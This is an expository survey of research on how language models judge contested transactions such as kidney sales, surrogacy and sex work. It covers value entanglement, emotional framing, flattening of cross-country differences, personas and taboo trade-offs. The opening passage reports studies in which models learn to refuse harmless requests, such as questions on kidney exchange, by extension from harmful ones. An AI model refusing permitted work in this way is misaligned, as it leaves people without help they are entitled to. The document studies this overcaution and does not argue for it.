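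The form of the example refusals may contribute too. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) sampled 256 examples from a safety-training collection and found that most of the refusals refuse first and give the reason afterwards. A model that imitates this order starts to refuse before it has written anything about why the request is harmful.

These studies show that refusal spreads from harmful requests to harmless ones in general. It is an inference that it also spreads from organ trafficking to kidney exchange, or from sex trafficking to legal sex work. The American ban on organ sales created a similar problem for kidney exchange until Congress amended it. If Zhao and colleagues' result holds for these cases, the spread changes the model's tendency to refuse more than its judgment, because the model still internally represents a wrongly refused request as harmless.

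### Value entanglement

Moral judgment can also affect answers to questions that are not about morality. In value entanglement, a model mixes different kinds of "good", for example by rating an object as cheaper because someone did wrong near it. In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) tested for this with sentences in which moral content and price are independent.

They started with 17 actions, of which seven were good, three neutral and seven bad, and paired each with an irrelevant object. Every action comes in four versions, with objects ranging from cheap to expensive, which makes 68 sentences. In one set, the narrator donates a kidney to save a stranger's life and notices the nurse's watch, which is a $25 Casio, a $450 Seiko, a $7,500 Omega or an even more expensive Patek Philippe. In another, the narrator sells counterfeit cancer medication next to a wall clock. Because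 every action appears with the full range of prices, how good the action is and how much the object costs are almost uncorrelated (r = 0.05, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one).

Models rated the economic value of these items from −10 (worth about nothing) to +10 (worth more than a million dollars). Ideally, the ratings would depend on the price and not on the action. In Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, they correlated 0.73 with morality and only 0.24 with price. In GPT-5.4 nano, the smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-5.4, they correlated 0.46 with morality and 0.60 with price. The paper's fuller results compare ratings with the logarithm of the price. They give slightly different price correlations for these two models and show how much models vary.

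| Model | Correlation of economic ratings with the model's moral ratings | Correlation of economic ratings with log price |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0.89 | 0.15 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.73 | 0.30 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.05 | 0.89 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.03 | 0.95 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.00 | 0.94 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −0.01 | 0.96 |

The effect is essentially absent from the ratings of the largest commercial models in the study. Size alone does not explain this, since GPT-OSS 20B shows almost no entanglement and Qwen3 235B, with more than ten times as many parameters, shows a lot. Models from the same family tend to resemble each other, so Cho and colleagues suspect that training methods matter more than size.

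Morality affected the economic ratings, but price did not affect the moral ratings. The price of a watch on a nurse's wrist should not affect them, because it has nothing to do with the morality of the donation. But this result doesn't show how price would affect moral ratings of a kidney sale, where the price is part of the deal and people object more when a rich patient pays a poor seller little.

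#### Inside the model

To see how models represent moral and economic value, the researchers averaged a model's activations over 48 sentences about good actions and subtracted the average over 48 sentences about terrible ones. They scaled the difference to length one to get the moral attribute vector, a direction *d* that points from bad to good. They made an economic vector the same way, using expensive things, such as a superyacht and a private island, and cheap ones, such as a paper airplane.

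The next step, projection, multiplies a sentence's activation *x* by the direction *d*, number by number, and adds up the results. The resulting score, *d·x*, measures how far the sentence lies in that direction. If a model kept the two kinds of value separate, the moral scores of the 68 sentences would not predict their economic scores. In Qwen2.5 7B, the correlation was 0.37 in an early layer but −0.80 in a middle one, where sentences about better actions tended to score as cheaper. The two kinds of value are clearly not independent in this model, but the change of sign does not fit a simple account in which everything good lies in the same direction.

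Projection shows only a correlation, so the team also used ablation, which changes a model's activations as it answers. In the formula *x′ = x − α(d·x)d*, setting α to 1 deletes the moral component of the activation, and setting it to 2 reverses that component. The team used reversal because deletion did not work reliably even on moral ratings. In Qwen2.5 7B, reversal raised the correlation between economic ratings and price from 0.20 to 0.55 at the most responsive layer, and two other open models showed the same pattern. Moral information therefore causes part of the pricing error. But reversal replaces the moral signal with its opposite, so 0.55 does not estimate how well the model would price things without a moral signal.

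Versions of three open models that had only been pretrained also showed entangled activations, so post-training cannot be the sole cause. Cho and colleagues suggest that a model represents deeds, objects and sentences similarly because people use the word "good" for all three, and that rewards in post-training strengthen the overlap. They have not tested either explanation.

#### What the result means for sales

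None of the 68 sentences describes a contested transaction. The kidney is a gift, and the sale of counterfeit medication is clearly harmful. The moral question is never about the priced object, which only appears beside a good, neutral or bad action. An entangled model might quote too low a price for a kidney because it judges the sale to be wrong, but the experiment did not test this.

The study also compared the models' estimates of economic value with retail prices, not human ratings. People too might undervalue a clock after reading that it hung beside a fraud, so the study does not establish that models are worse than people in this respect.

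A companion test on grammar includes human ratings, so it is better evidence that some models mix kinds of value that people keep separate. People rated the grammar of "I abandoned my children at a rest stop because they were being difficult" 8.22 out of 10, while Qwen2.5 7B gave it −3.77. Across the 68 sentences in the test, the correlation between moral and grammatical ratings was 0.05 among people and 0.46 in the model.

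### Disgust and other emotions

Emotional wording can change a model's verdict even when the action stays the same. In *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, Saim and Jiang (2026) took 4,678 morally disputed everyday situations from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. GPT-5.1 added a positive emotion to one copy of each situation and a negative emotion to another. One situation, buying a purebred puppy from a breeder instead of adopting from a shelter, is close to a repugnant transaction. In the altered versions, the buyer gets the puppy "feeling joy" or "feeling remorse". Seven models then rated each version from 1 (a clear moral violation) to 7 (entirely acceptable or praiseworthy).

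Emotions affected Qwen-3-8B's ratings the most. Positive emotions raised them by 1.21 points on average, and negative ones lowered them by 1.15. GPT-5.1's ratings changed by only +0.12 and −0.24. Gemini-3-Flash became slightly stricter after both positive and negative emotions, and two other models became slightly more lenient after negative ones. Disgust and anger strongly reduced acceptability ratings. Remorse raised them, perhaps because models learned from human writing that people forgive those who are sorry.

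A second test used sets of four claims about what someone deserves, two reasonable and two unreasonable. For example, a woman might reasonably expect her boyfriend to buy dinner because it is their anniversary, but not because she cheated on him. Adding an emotion led Llama-3.1-8B to rate the unreasonable claims above the reasonable ones in up to 20 percent of sets, compared with 3 or 4 percent for GPT-5.1.

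Four people also rated all three versions of 100 of the Reddit situations. Their average rating rose from 3.82 to 4.02 with positive emotions and to 4.07 with negative ones, and only one of the four followed the pattern typical of the models. Saim and Jiang conclude that people do not show the models' systematic shifts, but four raters are too few to establish that. The raters also saw every version of a situation and may have tried to be consistent, whereas the models rated each version separately. Qwen-3-8B's shifts differ greatly from the human ones, but GPT-5.1's are about the same size. The main difference is that negative emotions made GPT-5.1 stricter and the people more lenient.

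In these stories, the emotion belongs to the person who acts, not to an outsider disgusted by a deal. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) came closer to the outsider's case in *Sparks of Rationality* by inducing the emotion in the model that does the judging. They either prompted the model to take on a feeling or added a vector for the emotion to its activations. The 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 then rated short moral stories for wrongness and harm. Both methods of inducing disgust made its verdicts harsher overall, but it still condemned more harmful acts more severely. Disgust also made the model reject more unfair offers in a game about dividing money.

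The human benchmark is weak here as well. Tak and colleagues compared the model with published experiments rather than new participants, and they note that psychologists still dispute how large and reliable disgust's effect on human moral judgment is. If disgust makes a model's judgments harsher, the model may be reproducing human behaviour or exaggerating it.

Small open models produced the clearest shifts, but larger models also represent emotions internally. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, found such representations in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The practical worry is that a user who describes the scar and the blood would get a harsher verdict on a kidney sale than one who describes the same deal plainly. Researchers could test this by adding such details to Hild and Schmidhäuser's five stories, since human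 answers to the plain versions already exist.

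## Whether models keep the differences between countries

Telling a model that a puppy buyer feels remorse can change its verdict on the same purchase. Naming a different country should change some of its answers, because people in different countries disagree about which transactions are acceptable. Attitudes to prostitution vary considerably even among the five Nordic countries, so a model that gives the same answer for all five must be wrong about some of them.

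Most tests of whether models keep the differences between countries concern moral judgment in general. A few include single items on prostitution, gambling and bribery, one includes surrogacy, and none include kidney sales.

### A measure of flattening

Take one practice, such as paid surrogacy, and a set of countries with both survey scores and model scores. Then

*flattening ratio = variance of the model's scores between countries ÷ variance of the survey's scores between countries.*

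A ratio of 1 means the model's scores vary as much between countries as the survey's do, and a ratio of 0 means the model gives every country the same score. Suppose again that 70 percent of people in one country and 30 percent in another condemn paid surrogacy, and that a model puts the figures at 60 and 40. Both pairs average 50, but the survey figures are each 20 points from that average and the model's are each 10 points from it. Variance is the average of the squared distances, so the ratio is 100/400, or 0.25.

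Some researchers divide standard deviations instead, which gives 0.5 for the same answers. Anyone comparing two studies has to check which ratio each one uses.

The ratio does not measure direction, so a model that swapped the two countries, giving 30 percent for the first and 70 for the second, would score a perfect 1. Researchers therefore also need to calculate the correlation across countries between the model's scores and the survey's, one practice at a time.

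### How to get a moral score from a model

Small models that only continue text rarely give a usable answer to a survey question. Researchers can instead measure how likely the model finds two opposite statements, such as "In Kenya prostitution is always justifiable" and "In Kenya prostitution is never justifiable". The score is the difference between the logarithms of the two probabilities:

*Δ = log p(approving statement) − log p(condemning statement).*

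If the model assigns four times as much probability to the condemning statement, Δ is log(1/4), or about −1.4. In *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models*, Mohammadi, Papadopoulou and colleagues (2025) repeat this calculation with five pairs of words, including "right" and "wrong", and with a second template that begins "People in Kenya believe". They average the results so that the score doesn't depend on a single wording.

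The other method is to ask the model for a direct rating from −1 (always wrong) to +1 (always justifiable). Mohammadi and colleagues used this method for OpenAI's chat models, whose interface did not give them the probabilities they needed.

The two methods measure slightly different things. "Always justifiable" may be a rarer phrase than "never justifiable" on any topic, which would lower Δ equally for every country. This would make the model look stricter than it is, but would not change the differences between countries. A direct rating avoids this problem, but it depends on how the model uses a numerical scale.

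### The two Utrecht studies

A group at Utrecht University published two studies with these methods in 2025. Both compared the models with human answers from the World Values Survey, on 19 moral topics in 55 countries, and from a 2013 Pew Research Center survey, on eight topics in 39 countries. The group put all the survey answers on a scale from −1 to +1.

*Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* (Mohammadi, Meijer and colleagues, 2025) compared variances. The table shows its results for the World Values Survey and for gambling, which only Pew asked about. The ratios are calculated from those figures.

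| Source of scores | Variance, World Values Survey topics | Ratio to survey | Variance, gambling (Pew) | Ratio to survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.075 | 1 | 0.097 | 1 |
| Qwen 0.5B | 0.021 | 0.28 | 0.027 | 0.28 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.015 | 0.20 | 0.038 | 0.39 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.013 | 0.17 | 0.039 | 0.40 |
| OPT-125M | 0.012 | 0.16 | 0.032 | 0.33 |
| BLOOM 560M | 0.004 | 0.05 | 0.004 | 0.04 |

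Countries disagree less about gambling than about most of Pew's other topics, but in GPT-2 Medium's scores it was the second most divisive of the eight. For bribery, the variance between countries was 0.005 in GPT-2 Medium, 0.003 in OPT-125M and 0.001 in BLOOM. The paper doesn't give the survey variance for bribery, but it must be at least 0.018, because bribery isn't among the three topics with the lowest variances and the highest of those three was 0.018. GPT-2 Medium therefore kept at most 28 percent of the human variance, OPT-125M at most 17 percent and BLOOM at most 6 percent. Losing this variance matters less for bribery than it would for gambling, because bribery damages an institution that others depend on and few people would call it contested.

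Prostitution is the closest item in either survey to a standard repugnant transaction, but the paper gives no separate result for it. By the same reasoning, the variance for prostitution in the survey lies between 0.018 and 0.126.

#### Problems with the method

The ratios in the table are unreliable because the two sets of scores may not be in the same units. Survey scores must fall between −1 and +1, but a difference in log probabilities has no fixed limits, and the variance study doesn't describe converting it to the survey's scale. Doubling every model score would quadruple the model's variance and the ratio. The correlation between the models' variances and the survey's, however, doesn't depend on units. It would be positive if the models' scores tended to vary more between countries on the topics where the survey's scores do. On the World Values Survey, it was slightly negative for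 all five models, and none of the correlations was statistically significant.

The human figures are also flawed, because both studies replaced missing answers with 0 before averaging, although the survey's scale runs from 1 to 10. A person who declines to answer therefore counts as stricter than someone who answers "never justifiable". If the people who do answer average 4 and a tenth of the sample declines, the country's mean falls to 3.6. The variance study's justification, that zeros keep missing answers from affecting the averages, is wrong. A country where many people would rather not discuss prostitution will look stricter than it is, and some of the measured disagreement between countries may only be a difference in willingness to answer.

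The table also covers only small, early models. The largest has 774 million parameters, and GPT-2 dates from 2019. The variance study therefore supports a claim only about such models, and the unit-free result is better evidence for that claim than the ratios are.

### Why a high correlation can hide complete flattening

The other Utrecht study tested newer models, including GPT-4o, and reported correlations instead of variances. It pooled all country-topic pairs and correlated each model's scores with the survey's. GPT-4o reached 0.50 on the World Values Survey and 0.62 on Pew. Several open models, including the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, had negative correlations.

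Pooling makes these figures hard to interpret. Suppose a survey covers two practices in three countries, and a model gives the same answer about each practice in all three.

| | Country 1 | Country 2 | Country 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice A, survey | −0.9 | −0.8 | −0.7 |
| Practice A, model | −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| Practice B, survey | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Practice B, model | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

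The correlation over all six pairs is 0.99, but the model gives each practice the same score in every country, so the flattening ratio is 0 for both. Almost all the variation in the six survey scores comes from the gap between A and B, which the model gets right. Because people everywhere mind theft more than divorce, a model could also get a good pooled correlation on the World Values Survey by reproducing that difference.

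GPT-4o's 0.50 therefore shows that it could partly identify which practices people condemn, but not whether it could identify the countries where they condemn them. The same caution applies to *EvalMORAAL* (Mohammadi, Giachanou and Bagheri, 2025), a later paper from Utrecht in which the best of 20 models reached about 0.90 on the World Values Survey. The average was 0.82 for Western regions and 0.61 for the rest. A model that gave Western answers for every country would produce a gap in that direction.

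The study that tested GPT-4o also lists the topics with the largest and smallest errors, averaged over all its models. The average error was 0.80 for bribery and 0.49 for gambling, on a scale only 2 points long. Prostitution is on neither list, so its error is between about 0.51 and 0.60. These errors combine two mistakes, misjudging a practice everywhere and misjudging how countries differ, so they don't show whether the models flatten differences between countries either.

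### CIVICS and surrogacy

Neither Utrecht study covers surrogacy, but the earlier *CIVICS* (Pistilli, Leidinger and colleagues, 2024) does, and it took more care over language. It contains 699 statements on contested social questions in German, Italian, French, English and Turkish. Native or near-native speakers collected them from government documents, civil rights groups and news agencies, so the statements use words that people in those countries use.

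Of these statements, 33 concern surrogacy: 13 from Canada, seven each from Britain and Singapore, and six from Italy. The team tested open models by comparing the log probabilities of agreeing and disagreeing, and by letting the models answer at length. Models refused at different rates, but they consistently refused more often when a statement was in English or in translation. The models differed most clearly on immigration, LGBTQI rights and social welfare.

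CIVICS compares models with each other and has no human ratings, so it can't be used to calculate a flattening ratio. It also has only 33 surrogacy statements, 27 of them in English. The refusals still matter when testing models on contested sales. If a model declines to answer in one language but answers in another, apparent differences between countries may only be differences in how often it refused.

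### What current models know about countries

The best recent evidence is about everyday manners. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) used a survey in which 25,422 people in 90 societies rated 150 scenarios. Each scenario combined one of 15 behaviours, such as kissing or reading a newspaper, with one of ten situations. The researchers asked four models to estimate each society's average rating. The models answered on the same scale as the people, so the problem with units doesn't arise.

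All four models understated the differences between countries. The standard deviation of their ratings across countries, divided by that of the survey responses, was 0.49 for GPT-5, 0.47 for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 0.43 for GPT-5.4. Correcting for sampling noise in the survey changed these ratios little. Within a single society, the models spread their ratings across scenarios more widely than people did, so they were not just avoiding extreme numbers.

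The models were also poor at identifying which societies were stricter. Eriksson and colleagues calculated the correlation across societies separately for each scenario, which avoids the pooling problem, and the average correlations ranged from 0.23 to 0.33. Models do much better within one country. The same team cites earlier work in which models estimated everyday American norms more accurately than most Americans did.

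Accuracy depended heavily on the behaviour. Models distinguished societies fairly well on kissing and flirting but badly on talking. The more often people named vulgarity as the objection to a behaviour, the better the models did. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people write more openly about cultural differences of this kind, although their evidence covers only 15 behaviours. If they are right, models may predict more accurately where people object to sex work than where they object to lending at interest or raising prices after a storm, but nobody has tested this.

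When the prompt named no society, three of the four models gave answers closest to those they gave for the United States, and for the fourth the United States was second closest. These default answers were not especially close to what Americans themselves said in the survey. Between three and 23 other societies matched them better.

*Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) compared models on the 19 items about ethics in the World Values Survey, which include prostitution and bribery, and found that American values persist even in Chinese models.

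The human benchmark for the everyday norms is imperfect because, on average, 70 percent of respondents were students, and the samples aren't representative of their countries. But student averages were almost identical to full-sample averages, and asking GPT-5 specifically about students raised its correlation only from 0.28 to 0.30.

### Country personas and caricature

Researchers often get a model to answer for a country by giving it a persona, an instruction to answer as a person from that country. Companies and social scientists use many such personas as synthetic survey respondents, which cost far less than real ones. Personas can lead to caricature, the opposite of flattening, in which the model exaggerates the view that sets a group apart. Its answers then differ more between countries than real people's answers do.

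Caricature differs from exaggeration in that it makes personas from strict countries too strict and personas from permissive countries too permissive, so their average may be exactly right.

Chae, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Divergence Preservation*, built a measure that detects both failures. For each question, they average the countries' answer distributions and calculate how far each country lies from that average, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard distance between distributions. They divide the model's figure by the human one. A result below 100 percent indicates flattening, and one above 100 percent indicates caricature. The measure behaves much like a variance ratio. When they moved every country's real answers a fifth of the way towards the average, the measure fell to 62 percent on the World Values Survey, close to the 64 percent that a variance ratio would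 give.

They tested four small open models on six questions from the World Values Survey and on a personality test, with 300 simulated respondents per country. The type of persona decided which failure they got:

- With only a country of birth and residence, differences between countries were 184 to 501 percent of the human level.
- With one-line personas assigned to a country and expanded into profiles, they were 44 to 99 percent.
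- With detailed personas covering beliefs, personality and lifestyle, they were 14 to 59 percent.

The differences between countries are smaller with the detailed personas partly because of how the personas were designed. The researchers drew the attributes in the same way for every country, so the Kenyan and German personas got their beliefs and temperaments from the same pool.

A difference in tasks may explain why the barest personas produced caricature while Eriksson and colleagues found flattening, even though they too gave models little more than a country's name. Eriksson's team asked for a country's average, while Chae's team asked for individual answers, and a model given only a person's country will probably give much the same answer 300 times. In the two countries where 70 and 30 percent of people condemn surrogacy, a model that always gave the local majority's answer would produce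 100 and 0 percent, and the measure would rise to about 1,000 percent. If this inference is correct, the same model could flatten countries when it estimates averages and caricature them when it plays their inhabitants.

Either failure barely affects the usual accuracy scores. When Chae and colleagues erased every difference between countries from the real World Values Survey answers, the resulting error was only 9.3 percent of a typical model's error in their tests. The detailed personas had the best accuracy scores in most comparisons but flattened the differences between countries most in all of them. Conversely, Gemma-3-4B with one-line personas showed 99 percent as much difference between countries as the human answers did, but its answers were much further from the human ones than the largest Qwen model's were.

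Like the flattening ratio, the measure also ignores direction, so it does not show whether a model has the order of countries exactly backwards. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026), which uses the European Social Survey, points to questions whose scale runs the opposite way to the others. A model that misreads such a scale will put the strict countries at the permissive end, even if it has correct information about which countries are strict.

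Personas also don't always improve accuracy. In *Whose Norms?* (2026), Indian and American personas brought models' answers slightly closer to people's, Brazilian ones made almost no difference, and British and South African ones tended to make the match worse.

### Local languages and forecasts

A user in Cairo is more likely to write in Arabic than to tell a model to act as an Egyptian. In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) tested how much the language alone affects a model's answers. They put 101 questions from the World Values Survey to four models for 13 combinations of language and country. One version of the prompt contained only the question in the local language. The others each also did one of three things: named the user's country, asked the model to answer as a person from there, or asked it to predict how such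 a person would answer.

The table shows how much closer each prompt brought the models' answers to the real ones, compared with asking in English without naming a country. With that baseline prompt, the distances were about 0.31 to 0.37 on a scale from 0 to 1. A negative number means the prompt made the match worse.

| Model | Local language only | User's country named | Persona from the country | Prediction |
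|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Language alone had almost no effect or made the results worse. Prediction worked best for every model except Claude, for which it was no better than a persona. The gains were largest on religion, gender roles and work, and smaller on trust in institutions and democracy.

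Even the largest gain, from Gemini's predictions, closed only about a fifth of the distance. Some of the remaining distance is unavoidable, because Wedgwood and colleagues compared a single answer from the model with the whole range of answers in a country, and no single answer can match a divided population. Gemini also hedged or refused so often that 14 to 21 percent of its answers were unusable, and its score covers only the others.

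Other tests of language give mixed results. Eriksson and colleagues repeated part of their study in local languages, which removed between 22 and 69 percent of the shortfall in variation, depending on the model. But the added variation brought only two of the four models closer to the real differences. Algeria and Saudi Arabia are a useful test because the survey used the same Arabic questionnaire in both countries. No model recovered the difference between them in either English or Arabic.

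*Calibrated to Whom?* (Asseri and Asseri, 2026) used a questionnaire about cultural values to compare Saudi and American personas played by JEV, a model that returns a probability for each answer instead of writing text. The personas' answers differed in the expected direction in both languages tested, but the differences were smaller in Arabic. Without a persona, JEV's answers were closer to those of its American personas than to those of its Saudi personas.

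These findings suggest that users asking about surrogacy or sex work will get a better estimate of local opinion by asking for it directly than by hinting at the country. For example, "What would most people in Jordan think of this?" is likely to work better than asking in Arabic whether the practice is right or wrong. Wedgwood and colleagues take no position on whether an assistant should adjust its own moral judgment to the user's country.

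### Disagreement within a country

A model could match every country's average and still predict the same opinion for everyone within a country. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (Ziaei, 2026) measured the variation within countries separately. Each model received a short description of a real respondent to the World Values Survey, including age, country, religion and general values, and predicted that person's answer to a question. Ziaei divided the standard deviation of the predictions within each country by that of the real answers.

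The pretrained version of Llama 3.1 70B varied more than people did, with a ratio of 1.22. Supervised fine-tuning on example answers lowered the ratio to 0.59 and raised accuracy by less than one percentage point. Later training on preferences and rewards didn't restore the lost variety. This fits the earlier finding on abortion that example answers largely determine a model's stance. Among commercial models, the ratio was 0.65 for GPT-5.4-mini and 0.60 for Claude Opus 4.

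Training a model on survey answers made the problem worse. The most accurate model in the study, trained on 100,000 real answers, kept half of the spread in people's answers overall. It kept 70 to 87 percent for Western countries but 11 percent for Nigeria. If a minority of Nigerians saw nothing wrong with a practice, such a model's answers would rarely reflect their view.

This behaviour can raise a model's accuracy. Always choosing the most common answer to each question would be right 52.6 percent of the time, about as often as GPT-4o. Choosing the most common answer in each country would be right 63.2 percent of the time, better than any model in the study, even though it would give everyone in a country the same answer to a given question. The answers of any good predictor should also vary somewhat less than people's, because two people who fit the same description can answer differently,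 while the model makes one best guess for both.

That explanation is incomplete, because letting the most accurate model choose more randomly among its possible answers barely increased the spread. Developers control this randomness with a setting called temperature. Raising it from 0 to 1 moved the model's ratio only from 0.50 to 0.51, so the model was nearly certain of answers on which real people differ.

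Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, had more success with a different correction. Higher temperatures usually pull a model's average answer towards the middle of the scale, which would make a strict country look moderate. They therefore adjust the model's probability *p* for each answer *k*, whose position on the scale is *r*:

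*q(k) ∝ p(k)^(1/T) · exp(β·r(k)).*

Raising *T* spreads the answers out, and *β* then tilts them to restore the original average. *T* is set from other survey questions. The correction brought the spread of answers much closer to the human spread without changing the estimated averages.

Each of their personas describes what a real respondent told the World Values Survey about matters such as religion and authority, instead of giving a nationality or an age as personas usually do. These personas reduced errors for most combinations of model and country, with the largest reductions for countries that models represent poorly, such as Ghana. With country names alone, the models' answers moved only part of the way from a Western European default towards those of the target country.

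Such corrections may still be necessary with newer models. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Probable but Not Valid*, tested 47 text-generating models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, as stand-ins for Lithuanian employees in a workplace survey. The best model only matched a simple statistical model fitted to other employees' answers. Across ten product lines, the newest release was never clearly better than its predecessors, and in five it was clearly worse than an earlier one. The survey covers one country and no moral questions, so it cannot show whether the newest models still understate differences between countries.

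A researcher could use the method of Abels and colleagues to estimate Ghanaian opinion on paid surrogacy without asking any Ghanaians about surrogacy. The researcher would still need real Ghanaians' answers about their values, and nobody has yet checked whether such answers predict opinions on contested sales.

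## Whether models condemn more strongly than people do

A model could reproduce every difference between countries and still judge more harshly than people do in all of them. Several teams have compared how harshly models and people judge, but only one of their experiments, about the price of snow shovels after a storm, concerns a contested transaction. The others deal with factory safety, choosing between two kidney patients, unfair splits of money and remarks about gender. They are only indirect evidence of how a model would judge a kidney sale.

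### Three forms of exaggeration

A model can exaggerate people's disapproval by being harsher on average, by being more certain, or by responding less to circumstances such as the price or the benefit to patients. Suppose people rate a kidney sale from 1 (fine) to 7 (very wrong), once with a well-off seller and once with a poor one. In these invented figures, each model differs from people in one of the three ways.

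| | Average rating, well-off seller | Average rating, poor seller | Standard deviation of the ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3 | 4 | 1.5 |
| Harsher model | 5 | 6 | 1.5 |
| More certain model | 3 | 4 | 0.2 |
| Less responsive model | 3.5 | 3.5 | 1.5 |

The harsher model condemns both the well-off seller's sale and the poor seller's sale two points more strongly than people do on average. The more certain model matches people's average for both sales but almost never calls either one fine or appalling, as some people do. The less responsive model condemns the well-off seller's sale, which is the milder case, more strongly than people do and the poor seller's sale less strongly.

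Yes-or-no questions make harshness and certainty hard to separate. A model that always sides with the majority will look too harsh wherever most people would ban a deal and too lenient wherever most would allow it.

A model's certainty is also easy to misread, because researchers usually ask one model the same question many times and compare its answers with those of many people who each answered once. A person asked a hundred times would probably repeat herself too, so a model that never varies may be no more dogmatic than an ordinary person. It still represents a population poorly, and it gives the same opinion to many users.

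### Taboo, routine and tragic trade-offs

Psychologists have a theory of why some sales provoke outrage and others don't. Fiske and Tetlock (1997), in *Taboo Trade-offs*, argue that people organize their relationships in four basic ways:

- communal sharing, as when a family shares food without keeping count;
- authority ranking, as when soldiers obey officers;
- equality matching, as when every voter gets one ballot;
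- market pricing, as when a shopper pays for bread.

A trade-off becomes taboo when someone uses the rules of one of these arrangements to value something that belongs under another. People usually react worst when someone puts a price on something that belongs under communal sharing, as when a mother bills her children for dinner. They mind the reverse much less, and a baker who gives bread away seems generous. Cultures assign things to the four arrangements differently, so the same exchange can be ordinary in one place and taboo in another.

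A taboo trade-off differs from a merely difficult one, such as choosing between apples and oranges, because making the comparison is itself part of the offence. Someone who works out what a friendship is worth in dollars has already failed as a friend, whatever the figure.

In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000) tested how people react to three kinds of trade-off. A taboo trade-off sets something sacred against something ordinary, such as a child's life against money. A routine trade-off is between two ordinary things, such as a higher salary and a shorter commute. A tragic trade-off is between two sacred things, as when a surgeon has one liver and two dying children who need it.

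In their first experiment, student political activists judged 14 purchases. Five were routine, such as food or a house. The other nine exchanged money for something widely held sacred, including organs, surrogacy, sex, votes and adoption rights. Average outrage, on a scale from 1 to 7, was 4.48 for these nine and 2.68 for the routine purchases. Liberals, conservatives and socialists all reacted strongly. Libertarians barely reacted, though the study included only 12 of them.

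The second experiment described a hospital director who could spend $1 million either on a liver transplant for Johnny, a five-year-old boy, or on equipment and salaries. The 228 respondents were least outraged when he quickly chose Johnny (1.51). Outrage rose to 3.43 when he chose Johnny only after long thought. When he had to choose between Johnny and another sick boy, respondents were less outraged if he thought for a long time (3.18) than if he decided quickly (4.37).

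#### How reframing softens outrage

According to *Thinking the unthinkable* (Tetlock, 2003), people often accept a taboo trade-off once somebody presents it as routine or tragic. For instance, the hospital director could explain that $1 million of equipment would save other children, which presents the same decision as a choice between lives. Supporters of paid kidney donation do something similar when they point to the patients who die waiting for a kidney.

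Fiske and Tetlock suggest that officials who face such choices can also avoid blame by obscuring the trade-off, delaying it or passing it to someone else. They expect honest, transparent reasoning to be the least effective tactic. An assistant that openly weighs a kidney against a sum of money may therefore offend some users even if its reasoning is sound.

Framing also makes it harder to choose a human benchmark. *Tetlock and Taboo*, a blog post about this research, reports that 90 percent of people surveyed opposed markets in organs and adoption. Yet most respondents in the American kidney payment experiment, who had read about the shortage and a specific supervised scheme, supported paying donors. Although the two groups differed in more than the question they answered, a model that opposed organ sales nine times out of ten would match the first group and oppose them far more often than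 the second.

### Certainty about hard choices

People find taboo trade-offs easy and tragic ones hard. In *Crocodile Tears*, Hubbard, Kidd and Stupu tested whether models do too, using GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.2 90B in April 2025. They ran 15 trials per model, each with a taboo, a tragic and a routine trade-off. In one taboo case, the head of a company chose between making a factory safer and expanding production for profit. In one tragic case, the choice was between making a factory safer and reducing pollution.

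In each case the models chose an option, or the midpoint if they favoured neither, and then rated the decision's difficulty on a seven-point scale.

| Trade-off | Average difficulty | Trials choosing option 1 | Trials choosing neither | Trials choosing option 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taboo | 2.30 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Tragic | 4.69 | 52 | 6 | 2 |
| Routine | 4.93 | 26 | 31 | 3 |

In the taboo cases, option 1 was always the sacred one, so the models chose the sacred value in every trial. This is weak evidence of exaggeration, because most people would also put workers' safety ahead of profit. The case also differs from a contested sale, because nobody is buying or selling anything and the workers haven't agreed to the danger.

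The tragic cases are more informative. People split roughly evenly between the two options, but the models picked the same one in 52 of 60 trials while rating the decision as hard. Hubbard and colleagues chose their title to describe this mismatch between how hard the models said the choice was and how consistently they made it. Some of the agreement may arise because the models tend to favour whichever option comes first, since they also chose option 1 over option 2 by 26 to 3 in the routine cases.

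People also find tragic choices harder than routine ones, whereas the models rated the two about equally hard. But GPT-4o ranked the two as people do in 13 of its 15 trials, while Claude did so in only one.

#### Choosing between kidney patients

Models show similar certainty when choosing between two patients who need the same kidney. In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025), eight models and a group of human respondents chose between patients who differed in age, drinking habits and number of dependents. This allocation involves no money, so it resembles a tragic trade-off more than a sale.

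Across 14 pairs of patients, people chose the less popular patient 17.3 percent of the time. Among the models, the figure ranged from 0.2 percent for Llama 3.3 70B to 6.3 percent for Gemini 1.5 Pro, with GPT-4o at 3.0 percent.

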